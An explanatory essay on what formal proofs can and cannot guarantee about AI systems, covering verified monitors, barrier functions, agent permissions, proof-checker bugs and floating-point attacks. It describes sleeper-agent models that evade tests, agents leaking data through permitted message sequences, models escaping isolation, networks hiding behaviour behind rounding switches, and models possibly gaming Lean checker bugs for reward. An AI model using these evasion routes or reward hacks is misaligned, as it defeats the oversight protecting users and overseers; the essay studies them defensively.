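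The main difficulty is that nobody can explain some parts of a network. Each unexplained part may have only a small effect, and in practice these effects often cancel out. But unless the cancellation can be proved, a proof has to assume that they all increase the error. Gross and colleagues found that this assumption could make the calculated error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, even in a one-layer model.

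*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) applies the idea to a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. Until then, researchers had to devise a new proof by hand for each model and task. The paper sets out a general recipe based on a crosscoder, a separate network that describes the activity of many layers using one shared list of features. At each layer, the recipe multiplies the error so far by the most that the layer can stretch it, then adds the layer's own error. If every layer could triple an error, the error could be 81 times as large after four layers. The recipe gives useful limits on the error for single layers of ordinary units, but the limit for the whole model is too loose to be useful.

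Even a good compact proof would only guarantee average performance. The 95.3% guarantee allows up to about 790,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs, and doesn't show which inputs produce them. That may be acceptable in a model that finds the largest number, but not in one that must never explain how to make a nerve agent.

### What 3,000 clean tests show

Developers can test models of any size and derive a statistical guarantee from the results. If a model fails on a fraction p of prompts, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n. So if 3,000 randomly chosen prompts produce no failures, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

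Statistical verification needs no knowledge of the model's internals, which makes it attractive for large networks. *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025) presents it as a way to replace absolute guarantees with probabilistic ones that can still be computed for networks with millions of parameters.

But a limit of 0.1% is weak for a popular product. A service that answers 100 million prompts a day could fail on 100,000 of them and stay within that limit. To lower the limit to one in a billion, the developer would need three billion trials without a failure.

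The calculation also requires the test prompts to come from the same mixture as the prompts in use. A model might fail on 2% of Welsh prompts and never on English ones. If 1% of the test prompts are in Welsh, a test of 3,000 includes about 30 of them, and the model has a better than even chance of passing all 30. The developer would then report a failure rate below 0.1%. That may be correct for the tested mixture, but a Welsh-language service using the model would have a failure rate 20 times that limit.

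The limit also does not apply to an attacker, who needs only one failure, as with altered photographs. If only one in a billion of the possible 20-token prompts caused a failure, about 10^85 prompts would still do so, and the attacker could use the same one every time.

Finally, the model may behave differently in tests than in use. Researchers have trained "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a particular trigger appears in the prompt. If the trigger never appears in the tests, no number of them can show how the model responds to it. Testing has the same weakness when a model can tell that it is being tested. A proof avoids this weakness if its specification covers the inputs that contain the trigger, because the proof holds for every input the specification covers, not just a sample.

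Randomised smoothing combines sampling with proof, and its certificates hold against an attacker who stays within the permitted changes. For text, *CluCERT* (2025) generates 1,000 versions of each input by substituting words and certifies a language model's answers on tasks such as sentiment analysis and school mathematics.

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) favours smoothing for large models. It describes an earlier defence that randomly deletes tokens to counter text that an attacker adds to a prompt. The certified accuracy of that defence depends closely on how well its detector recognises the original prompt.

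### Could better understanding make proofs possible?

There is reason for optimism because researchers can improve the models and the explanations as well as the verifiers. The group-operation networks show how much a better explanation can help. Researchers can also use certificates to correct existing explanations. Earlier research had identified two attention heads in GPT-2 small that detect repeated names. Zhang and colleagues certified that one head kept its main target under very small changes in all 60 test sentences, but they could certify this for the other head in only one sentence.

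Large models are too complicated to explain by hand, so researchers often train a simpler stand-in network whose features people can label. Ladner and Althoff show that this approach can fail when a request is reworded with synonyms. In one example, the leading features for the original request describe culturing a pathogen, so a safety auditor would block it. For the reworded request, the leading features describe workplace culture, so the auditor would let it through.

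Training can make the stand-ins more faithful. For one layer of GPT-2, Ladner and Althoff retrained the stand-in with the verifier's bounds in the training objective, which cut the proven limit on its error by about 90%. They hope to eventually verify a whole model one block at a time, by proving that everything one block can output lies within the region already verified for the next. In the layer they retrained, the verified region is still about five times too small. Of the 20 leading features for a sentence, only two or three provably survive synonym changes, which they attribute partly to the fragility of GPT-2.

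Engineers could also build models with proof in mind from the start. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for writing, training and checking networks inside the proof assistant Lean, including networks with the kind of attention that GPT models use. This removes the risk that a verifier analyses a slightly different network from the one that runs. The proof does not cover code that runs on graphics processors.

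AI that writes formal proofs could speed up these advances by taking over work that researchers now do by hand. But none of the advances so far gives a guarantee about open-ended behaviour. Gross and colleagues could prove an accuracy figure for their model because each of its 16.8 million inputs has one correct answer that a simple program can compute. An equally good proof for the story-writing model would show how well it predicts the next word in a collection of stories, not whether the stories it writes are suitable for children.

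## Can a system be guaranteed if its learned part cannot?

Sometimes it can. If every action has to pass through a single point before it takes effect, engineers can put a small program there and prove that it blocks dangerous actions. The proof holds whatever the learned part proposes, so they don't have to prove anything about that part.

ARIA's gatekeeper was a version of this idea, which control engineers have used for decades under the name "Simplex architecture". It has three parts: an unverified advanced controller, a simple controller known to be safe, and a runtime monitor that switches between them. The advanced controller, which might be a neural network, runs the system in normal conditions, and the monitor checks each of its commands. If a command could lead to a state from which the safe controller couldn't recover, the monitor rejects it and the safe controller takes over.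 The proof covers only the monitor, the safe controller and a world model.

### A braking monitor

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. A neural network issues a new command every half second, with a maximum acceleration of 2 m/s². The safe controller only brakes, at 5 m/s².

If the network asks for full acceleration, the car will cover

20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 m

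in the next half second and reach 21 m/s. Braking from that speed takes 21²/(2 × 5) = 44.1 m. The car therefore needs 54.35 m, and the monitor rejects the command if the gap is any smaller.

The monitor interferes no more than it has to. With a gap of 52 m, it rejects acceleration but lets the network hold its speed, because holding speed takes 10 m over the half second and stopping then takes 40 m. Below 50 m the network has to slow down, and at 40 m it has to brake fully.

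This works for a journey of any length, because the monitor approves a command only after checking that the car could still stop afterwards. Braking is therefore always available when the next command arrives. Sirman and colleagues used the same argument by induction for repeated drug doses. The car wouldn't hit the obstacle even if the network were badly trained or an attacker replaced it with a random-number generator.

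On a wet road, the brakes might slow the car at only 3 m/s². Stopping from 21 m/s then takes 73.5 m, and the car needs 83.75 m in all. A monitor that still uses 5 m/s² will approve full acceleration at 54.35 m from the obstacle. Half a second later the car has 44.1 m left, and it hits the obstacle at about 13 m/s (48 km/h). The proof is still valid, but its assumption about the brakes is no longer true.

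Engineers could assume 3 m/s² all the time, but then the car would need an extra 29.4 m on dry roads too. They could instead have the monitor use that value only when it rains, but then the guarantee would depend on a rain sensor.

The gap is also a measurement. If a radar is never wrong by more than 2 m, the monitor can require a gap of 56.35 m. If the measurement comes from a camera and a neural network, the guarantee again depends on a learned system, whose errors are much harder to bound.

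The design also needs a safe fallback action. Stopping can work for a car but not for an aeroplane in flight, and a chatbot can't safely go silent when the person it is talking to has taken an overdose.

### Barrier functions

The stopping rule can take the form of a function of the gap d and the speed v:

h(d, v) = d − v²/10

This is the number of metres to spare if the car brakes now at 5 m/s². It is an example of a barrier function, which has to meet three conditions:

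- It is negative in every unsafe state. Here those are the states in which the car has passed the obstacle's position, so d is below zero.
- It is zero or more in every state in which the system may start.
- Whenever it is zero or more, some available action keeps it that way. Here the action is full braking, which reduces the gap and the stopping distance by the same amount, so h stays constant.

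Together these conditions mean that a system that starts in a safe state can stay safe forever. The monitor only has to calculate what h would be after each command. After full acceleration, h would be (d − 10.25) − 44.1, which is zero or more exactly when d is at least 54.35.

Engineers often limit how fast h may fall, so that the monitor steps in gradually. Suppose h must retain at least half its value from one step to the next. At 60 m and 20 m/s, h is 20. Accelerating would reduce h to 5.65, so the monitor blocks it, even though the car could still stop. Holding the speed would reduce h to exactly 10, which the rule allows.

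### Learned certificates

The car's barrier function can be derived from school physics, but nobody may be able to write one down for a walking robot. Engineers can instead train a neural network to act as h and then use a verifier to check the three conditions. If the conditions hold, the network is a valid certificate of safety, regardless of how it was trained.

Suppose the car never exceeds 20 m/s, and training first produces

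h = d − 2v

The verifier looks for a state in which h is zero or more but full braking makes it negative. It might find v = 20 and d = 40, where h is zero. After half a second of braking, the speed is 17.5 m/s and the gap is 30.6 m, so h is about −4.4. The car is in no danger, because 40 m is just enough to stop. The candidate certificate has failed, not the car. The engineers add this state to the training data and try again, and the next attempt might be

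h = d − 2v − 2 · ReLU(v − 10)

This h works because braking never lowers it. At 5 m/s², slowing by 1 m/s takes 0.2 seconds, in which the car travels at most 0.2v metres. That is at most 2 m at speeds up to 10 m/s and at most 4 m at speeds up to 20 m/s. The terms that h subtracts shrink by 2 m and 4 m respectively, which is enough to offset the distance travelled.

The certificate is valid but conservative, since it requires 60 m at 20 m/s when 40 m would be enough. A network with more ReLU units could follow the true curve more closely, but the verifier would have more cases to check.

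Learned certificates are hard to verify for the same reasons as other neural networks. Their conditions must hold throughout a region of states, as in the drone benchmark on which two well-known tools proved nothing. The checker is also no longer a small program, and a monitor that uses a learned h is only as trustworthy as the verifier that checked it.

### Permissions for AI agents

AI agents act by calling tools, which are programs that read files, send messages or spend money. Each call consists of a tool's name and some structured data, such as an amount and an account number. A runtime monitor can check this data before the tool runs, using formally stated permissions. An agent that handles refunds for a shop might have these:

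- It may read an order only if the order belongs to the customer it is talking to.
- It may send a refund only to the card that paid, and for no more than the price.
- Its refunds may total at most $2,000 a day.
- Once it has read a customer's data, it may send messages only to that customer.

To enforce the daily limit, the monitor has to keep a running total s of the day's payments and allow a payment p only if s + p ≤ 2,000. A limit of $50 per refund would not be enough, because the agent could issue a thousand refunds.

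These rules hold whatever happens inside the model. If a customer's message tricked the agent into trying to send $5,000 to a stranger's account, the monitor would block the payment because it checks the account number, however persuasive the message was. *Subversion resistance for free from formal verification* argues more generally that a proof can rule out many kinds of attack that nobody has thought of. The essay adds that a proof protects us only if the specification actually blocks the bad behaviour.

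An agent can do a lot of harm using only the actions it is permitted to take. The refund agent could give away $2,000 a day to people with no valid claim, turn down everyone who has one, or tell a customer that a faulty heater is safe to use. A coding agent with permission to edit a project can use it to fix a security flaw or to insert one. To block these actions, the rules would have to define a valid claim, safe advice or good code, and nobody has a formula for safe advice.

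An agent can also get round a rule by combining permitted actions. Suppose the only messages it may send an outsider are "approved" and "declined". A sequence of twenty such messages can encode any of about a million values, which is enough to leak a six-digit passcode. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* lists such leaks, known as side channels, and mismatches between the specification and the world as the weaknesses that remain after a program has been proved to match its specification.

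Stricter permissions prevent more harm but also more useful work, and very broad ones prevent almost nothing. For example, a list of approved tools does little to restrict an agent that may run any program it writes.

The monitor is useful only if the agent cannot bypass it, and the models that attacked Hugging Face had first broken out of their isolated environment. Keeping an agent inside its environment depends on the operating system and other conventional software, the kind of software to which formal verification has been applied longest.

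### seL4 and a helicopter

seL4, the operating-system core mentioned earlier, decides which program may use which memory and devices. It consists of 8,700 lines of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), which puts the proof at 200,000 lines and 20 person-years, slightly below the 22 person-years quoted earlier. That is 23 lines of proof for each line of code, and about 435 lines of verified code per person per year. Linux has more than 30 million lines. At the same rate, verifying it would take about 70,000 person-years.

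An Australian team completed the original proof of seL4 in 2009. It shows that the C code does what its formal specification describes. Later proofs extended this to the compiled code and showed that seL4 keeps programs apart when its owner configures it to.

DARPA's HACMS programme, which began in 2012, applied seL4 to vehicles. Its engineers divided the onboard computer into compartments, put the flight controls in some and unverified software in others, and relied on seL4 to keep them separate. In 2015, DARPA gave professional hackers six weeks to attack Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. DARPA let them start with control of one compartment, but they never reached the flight controls.

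Six weeks of failed attacks don't rule out that a better team would have succeeded, but the proof gives a reason to expect other attackers to fail too, provided its assumptions hold. One assumption is that the hardware works as described. Spectre, a family of processor flaws published in 2018, lets programs leak data through differences in timing, which seL4's proofs do not cover.

### How much cheaper have proofs become?

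AI models began to change these costs in 2025. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) measured how often they could write a program together with a proof that it met a given specification. Success depended heavily on the language:

| Language | Success rate | Likely reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82.2% | An automatic solver does much of the proof |
| Verus, for Rust programs | 44.2% | Proofs must deal with machine details, such as numbers too large to store |
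| Lean | 26.8% | Models had trained mostly on Lean proofs of mathematics |

The Lean result probably understates what the models could do, because they saw the state of their unfinished proof only five times per task, whereas a person sees it constantly. All the models together solved only 7.6% of one set of Lean problems, which were about a library for numerical computing.

Dafny's users still have to help the solver with annotations, such as a statement of what stays true each time a loop runs. Most programmers have never learned to write these, as Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) points out, but language models are now good at it. On a test where models are given a finished Dafny program and have to write only the proof, the best model's score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in 2025, and the models together reached 96%.

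The tasks in such tests are small, and larger proofs still needed supervision at that stage. In *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, the verification company Galois found that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, could complete many complex proof steps alone but needed an expert as its "project manager".

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described work with the company Theorem on 123 widely used open-source libraries. The team started with fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. They turned these tests into specifications by replacing "these random inputs" with "every input under 64 MB".

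Claude then wrote the proofs, and the proof assistant Rocq checked them. They cover 239 fuzz tests and took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), which is 900 times the length of seL4's original proof. The proofs are about compiled programs, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct.

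A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), adds that a program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof. During the work, Claude found and repaired hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

Most of these proofs establish much less than seL4's does. They show only that a program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A library that misread every file without crashing could still pass. The proofs also assume that the program does one thing at a time, with a fixed amount of memory, under Linux on a RISC-V processor. Most phones and laptops have other processors and run different compiled code. EconoTimes mentions that Anthropic is publishing specifications for programs it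 could not prove, so Claude did not succeed every time.

Claude also proved some stronger properties. It showed that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression method, follows the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that the interpreter matches a formal account of how Python behaves. The researchers ran 1.7 million random programs on both this interpreter and real Python, and the results agreed 99.95% of the time. OpenNET describes the roughly 850 mismatches as known edge cases. The researchers still needed to test the interpreter because a proof can't show that the formal account describes Python correctly.

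Other results from 2026 suggest the same. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reports that one person with consumer AI subscriptions took five weeks to build and verify a whole system, from an application down to a chip design ready for manufacture. The proofs are stronger for some layers than for others, and the author, a specialist in formal methods, doesn't claim that other people could do the same. In mathematics, an Anthropic model took 11 days to turn Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check, which mathematicians had expected to take years. SiliconANGLE reports that several dozen agents proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in the process, and that a first attempt failed.

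Proof has become cheaper, but it is unclear by how much. The start-up that Clark describes paid about 23 cents per line of Lean, while seL4's proof cost about $20 a line if a person-year costs $200,000. The two are hard to compare because the seL4 team had to invent many of its methods. Lines are also a poor unit, since AI-written proofs may be much longer than necessary. The saving in time is clearer. Work that once took expert teams years now sometimes takes weeks, at least when the specification is simple or already exists.

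### The software that AI runs on

Proofs that are easier to produce could help protect AI systems themselves. RAND, a US research institute, has studied whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure that AI runs on. *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (Society Speaks, 2026) sets out this question. The answer probably depends on the layer. Encryption, start-up code and the software that isolates customers from each other are fairly small and change slowly, and engineers can say exactly what they should do, whereas the libraries used for training models are enormous and change all the time.

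RAND is also paying for an experiment on one of the easier pieces. Galois' *High Voltage* describes an attempt to verify about 1,200 lines of Linux code with the help of AI. The code performs the "handshake" in WireGuard, in which two computers agree on the keys for a private connection. Verifying it at seL4's rate would take nearly three person-years. The project aims to prove that the code follows the WireGuard protocol and makes no memory errors. Because the code is already in use, it is a better test of the method than a program designed to be easy to verify.

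The software that serves a language model to its users is harder to verify. Keystone, a project with collaborators at Imperial College London and EPFL, is building a verified version with funding from ARIA. Queries from several customers often share one graphics processor, so a flaw could expose one customer's data to another or shut down a service that hospitals and governments rely on. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* describes such software as critical infrastructure for these reasons.

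The code that runs on the graphics processor sits below the serving software. Nobody can prove anything about this code without a formal description of what the processor's instructions do. According to Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, the start-up SF-Tensor is writing one in Lean for PTX, a low-level language for NVIDIA's chips.

Simplifying the system is another option. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes running AI models at sites that have as few features as possible and use formal methods for their most critical components. RAND considers these sites feasible with existing technology. They would have fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for uses such as national security and emergency response, not for general business.

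All of this could make it harder to steal a model or spy on its users, and harder for an agent to escape, but it would not improve the model's answers.

### Can a proof checker be wrong?

An AI-written proof is only as reliable as the program that checks it. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does the checking. If a flaw lets the kernel accept a contradiction, passing its check no longer shows that a statement is true, because anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose the kernel accepts both "A" and "not A". From "A" we can conclude "A or B", where B is any statement, even a false one. Since "not A" rules out A, we can then conclude B.

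In July 2026, developers fixed two such flaws in Lean's kernel. Patrick Hulin found one with help from the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Sol. That flaw let a malicious program make the kernel accept any theorem, but only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel. Lean (2026) notes that such a program could already fake proofs in simpler ways, and that the recommended tool for checking proofs that may have been written to deceive was unaffected.

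The other flaw was a bug in how Lean's kernel handled certain nested definitions. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that relied on this bug. The conjecture, a famous open problem, is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. The disproof had no marked gaps, and Lean accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers released a fix within an hour. This account comes from Lean's own post-mortem, as quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

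The software around the kernel can fail too. Lean can evaluate an expression by following its logical definition or, much faster, by running compiled code. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) found a case in which the two disagree, though the kernel itself was not at fault. When an expression extracts one character from a text at an extremely distant position, the logical definition gives an empty string, while the compiled code gives the whole original text. Anyone who allows both methods in one proof can derive a contradiction and, from that, Fermat's Last Theorem.

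A correct proof can also rest on a false assumption. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, published on kirancodes.me, describes a fuzz test that found a memory error when run on a verified version of zlib. The error was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs, which the proof assumed was correct.

Bugs like these matter more when AI writes the proofs. A mathematician who finds one will probably report it, but developers train AI models by rewarding proofs that the checker accepts, and exploiting a bug is a very easy way to earn that reward. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two people bet on whether models will cheat this way. Max, who bets that they will, argues that this kind of training consistently produces models that cheat, and suspects that it may already have happened with Lean.

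The best defence is to check important proofs again with a second, independently written checker, since two programs are unlikely to share the same bug. Checking a proof again takes far less work than finding it. Users can also keep the checker in a separate process from anything the AI wrote, and reject proofs that rely on compiled code.

A second checker can't help with a weak specification. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that its output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and any correct checker will accept the proof. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

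In real software the missing condition is seldom so obvious. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, asked an AI model to formalise some of Anthropic's software in Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real but point out that this didn't show the software was correct, because the proofs were about a model of the code and the AI had chosen what to include in it. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes writing specifications and choosing assumptions. Their company sells this expertise, but Claude's Python interpreter supports their point, since it needed 1.7 million tests of something that no proof could settle.

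Engineers can test a specification by writing plainly wrong programs, or having a second AI model write them, and checking whether any meet the specification. Each one that does exposes a missing condition, though failing to find one doesn't prove that the specification is complete.

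## Where do mathematical guarantees fall short?

A proof about an AI system depends on a specification, a description of the system and, if the system acts on anything outside itself, a world model. Even a flawless proof can mislead if one of these doesn't match reality. Some mismatches are unavoidable in principle, while others remain because removing them would take too many resources or nobody yet knows how.

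### Proving the wrong thing

A network can be locally robust and still wrong. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) follows the usual practice of comparing the network's label for each nearby input with its label for the central one. If a network misreads an 80 km/h sign as a 30, a verifier may therefore prove that the network also reads every similar image as a 30.

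Certified accuracy counts only images that the network labels correctly, but it assumes that every image within the permitted distance deserves the same label, although nobody has checked those images. For example, a few strokes can turn the 3 on a 30 sign into an 8. If the permitted change is large enough to add those strokes, a network that correctly reads a 30 sign and is provably robust around it must misread some 80 signs.

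Zhang and Sun tried to measure the effect in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024). They counted an image towards the score only if the network correctly labelled both the image and a large sample of its neighbours. The score fell from 73.8% to 41.7% on FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, and from 60.1% to 54.3% on CIFAR-10. These figures are rough because the true labels of the neighbours are uncertain too.

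Engineers can sometimes avoid a concept they can't define by specifying the behaviour of the whole system. Nobody has a formula for "recognises pedestrians", but "keeps at least two metres from every object" is a condition on distances. Current knowledge limits how many specifications like this engineers can find. Even with better specifications, a proof only connects one formal statement to another. It cannot show that a formula captures what people wanted, because what they wanted was not a formal statement.

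### Describing the world

The two-metre rule is easy to state, but proving that a car follows it requires a world model that connects camera images to distances, steering commands to motion, and the car to everyone else on the road. The wet-road example showed that a wrong assumption about brakes can make a valid proof useless, and other people are harder to model than brakes. If the model lets other drivers do anything physically possible, no controller is safe, because a car one metre to the side that swerves at 2 m/s will hit the controlled car in half a second. Engineers therefore have to assume some limit on how other drivers behave, and the proof covers only drivers who stay within it.

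A proof cannot establish that its own assumptions about the world are true, so they have to be supported by measurements. For brakes and motors, engineers can mostly manage this by measuring the parts, adding a safety margin and accepting a slower car. This is harder for a chatbot's effect on its reader, because nobody currently has equations that predict what the reader will believe or do after reading an answer.

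### Retraining and new conditions

A network needs a new proof each time it is retrained. This takes a modern verifier only minutes for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, but much longer for the wildfire detector. At the rates Refaeli and colleagues reported, repeating the detector's blur checks would take more than 6,000 hours (over eight months) on one graphics processor, and most of that time would be spent on checks that end without an answer. A system that keeps learning while in use would need new proofs continually, so it makes more sense to put a fixed, verified monitor around it.

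The conditions in which a model is used can also change while its weights stay the same. How much this matters depends on what the proof covers. The proof about vancomycin doses covers every patient within its stated ranges, so a new patient within those ranges needs no new proof. Proofs of local robustness are more easily outdated because they cover only inputs close to specific examples. If a factory replaces its cameras, the old certificates may not cover any of the new pictures.

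An assumption can also become false over time, for example when a car's brakes wear out. A runtime monitor can compare the car's actual braking with the value assumed in the proof and lower the speed limit if the brakes are weaker. But the monitor may detect the fault only when the car brakes hard, which could be too late.

### Rounding

Most proofs about neural networks assume exact real numbers, but computers round to a limited number of digits. Standard double precision keeps 53 binary digits, which is enough for every whole number up to about 9 × 10^15. Just above that, only even numbers fit. A computer therefore rounds 10^16 + 1 to 10^16, so (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0, while (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives the correct answer, 1.

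Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point errors to break a verifier's guarantees. They dimmed an image until the verifier could only just prove the network robust, then searched the supposedly safe region for an image that the running network classified differently. This worked in 82 of 320 cases, which covered 64 images and five ways of carrying out the network's calculations.

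An attacker who can design the network can do far more damage. Szász and colleagues added a unit that computes 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, which gives 0 in single precision (24 binary digits) and 1 in double precision. The result switches hidden behaviour on or off. One such network classified 98.11% of handwritten digits correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision.

Another of their networks behaves differently depending on the order in which numbers are added, which software chooses for speed. On the same graphics processor, it scored 0.11% with images processed one at a time and 98.11% with ten at a time. The researchers tested eight verifiers, including β-CROWN, a core part of the competition winner α,β-CROWN. All eight missed the precision switch and the hardest of the three order switches, although that order switch never activated in the settings they tried.

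Exact arithmetic in the verifier doesn't eliminate rounding errors, because the network still rounds. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows this with a formally verified certifier that uses exact fractions. The certifier calculates a number L that limits how quickly the gap between two scores can shrink as the input moves. Without rounding, if the gap is 2 and L is 5, moving the input by 0.3 can shrink the gap by at most 1.5, so the answer can't change.

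For ordinary networks, Murray found false certificates only at distances of about two millionths or less, and none of the certified test images failed at the standard distances. Murray then tampered with a digit classifier by adding a million to every unit in its last hidden layer and cancelling the addition at the output. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but in single precision, rounding such large numbers loses the small differences that separate one class from another. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but Murray found counterexamples for 24 of them. In a similar test on CIFAR-10, 370 certificates failed, or 7.9%.

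Murray's remedy is to calculate a separate limit on the rounding error and require the gap between the scores to exceed that as well. The method can tighten the limit by first measuring the network's errors against a double-precision run. The table gives the share of test images that were both certified and correctly classified in single precision:

| Images | Assuming exact arithmetic | Allowing for rounding | Allowing for rounding, with measurements |
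|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |

In double precision, allowing for rounding carried no penalty on any of these networks. Rounding can therefore be handled for networks like these, given enough computing resources. How to handle it is not yet known for specialised AI chips and highly optimised software, whose arithmetic doesn't follow the standard rules that Murray's proofs assume. Murray developed those proofs in Rocq with AI help and audited the definitions and theorem statements, but the experiments used a separate program that nobody has verified.

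### Undecidable questions

Verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, but a complete verifier does finish eventually. For some systems, no verifier can promise even that.

A recurrent network reads a sequence of any length and keeps its memory in a few numbers that it updates at every step. With exact arithmetic, a single number can hold an unlimited amount of information. Suppose the network stores a list of 1s and 3s as the decimal digits of s = 0.313. To put a 1 at the front, it computes (s + 1)/10 = 0.1313. To read the first digit, it computes

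ReLU(10s − 2) − ReLU(10s − 3)

which is 0 if the digit is 1 and 1 if the digit is 3. With two such lists, a network can imitate any computer program.

Questions about recurrent networks include the halting problem of determining whether a given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. One consequence, which Bollig covers, is that no algorithm can decide for every recurrent network whether it accepts at least one input sequence.

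This is a theoretical limit for idealised networks. A real computer stores each number with a fixed number of digits, so a network whose memory consists of 100 32-bit numbers has at most 2^3200 states. A verifier could in theory check them all, but that would take far too much computation to be practical.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies similar reasoning to any AI able to run arbitrary programs. It relies on Rice's theorem, under which no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have that property or none do. For any program P, one can write a new program that runs P harmlessly in isolation and then deletes all your files. The new program is safe exactly when P never stops, so an algorithm that recognised every safe program would solve the halting problem.

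The paper also uses Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem. If a consistent set of formal rules includes ordinary arithmetic and a program can check its proofs, some true statements can't be proved from those rules. An AI could therefore be safe even if the rules can't be used to prove that it is.

These theorems rule out a universal safety checker that accepts any AI, always answers and is never wrong, but they still allow proofs about particular systems. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program keeps its users' data separate, yet engineers proved that the seL4 kernel does when configured to. If a verifier returns "unknown", engineers can redesign the system until the verifier can reach an answer.

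### Overlapping classes

Overlap in the data also limits the accuracy that can be guaranteed. Imagine two equally common species of fish, one with lengths spread evenly from 10 to 40 cm and the other from 30 to 60 cm. A third of each species falls in the overlap, where length can't tell them apart. The best possible classifier puts the boundary somewhere in the overlap, say at 35 cm, and gets 83% of the fish right.

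Now suppose the answer must stay the same if the length changes by up to 5 cm. Every fish between 30 and 40 cm is too close to the boundary, so the classifier can be both right and robust for only 67% of the fish. Neither moving the boundary nor better training helps. If the species were separated by a gap of at least 10 cm, robustness would not reduce accuracy.

The Bayes error is the lowest error any classifier can achieve. Zhang and Sun prove that a robustness requirement cannot lower this minimum and may raise it, because it forces neighbouring inputs from different classes to share a label. For CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 2 steps out of 255, they put the upper limit on certified accuracy at 67.49%. The best published result they cite, from 2023, is 62.84%.

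The theorem establishes a limit in principle, but 67.49% is only an estimate of it. Zhang and Sun had to infer from a limited sample how images of each class are distributed across 3,072 dimensions. Kaulen's measurements give a reason to doubt the estimate. At the same distance, α,β-CROWN certified 66.0% of images for one network and ran out of time on another 6.6%. If the network is robust on even a quarter of those unresolved images, it is robust on more than 67.49% of all images.

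The limit also depends on the sensor. Classes overlap partly because a 32-by-32-pixel photograph discards information, and a sharper camera might separate images that look alike at that size. Engineers can also require robustness over a smaller distance, or let the classifier decline to answer near a boundary.

### What did NIST prove?

In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can protect an AI system from every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the rules and filters that block forbidden requests. The announcement is based on *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), which *IEEE Security & Privacy* published in May 2026.

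Vassilev's main theorem concerns a checker, a program that takes a statement and a proposed proof and accepts them only if the statement is true and the proof is valid. For every checker of statements about forbidden prompts, there is at least one true statement that it won't accept with any proof. Vassilev assumes that prompts can be of any length and that computing power is unlimited. The theorem's proof also requires infinitely many forbidden prompts, which Vassilev obtains by adding harmless text to an existing one.

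The unprovable statement is "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits", where x is a forbidden prompt. There are only finitely many programs of up to n bits, so the statement must be true for some x. A program can search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some x, and then output that x. The program must contain the number n, which takes few bits (about 20 if n is a million), and the rest of it has a fixed length. If n is large enough, the whole program is therefore shorter than n bits. If it found a proof, it would output x and make the statement false, so no such proof can exist.

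This argument, adapted from Gregory Chaitin's 1974 work, is a sound way to show that some truths are unprovable. But the unprovable truth is about the length of the shortest program that prints a prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without determining that length. Vassilev defines the forbidden prompts as those that the policy blocks, so the guardrails already stop every prompt in the proof. The proof therefore doesn't support the paper's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy.

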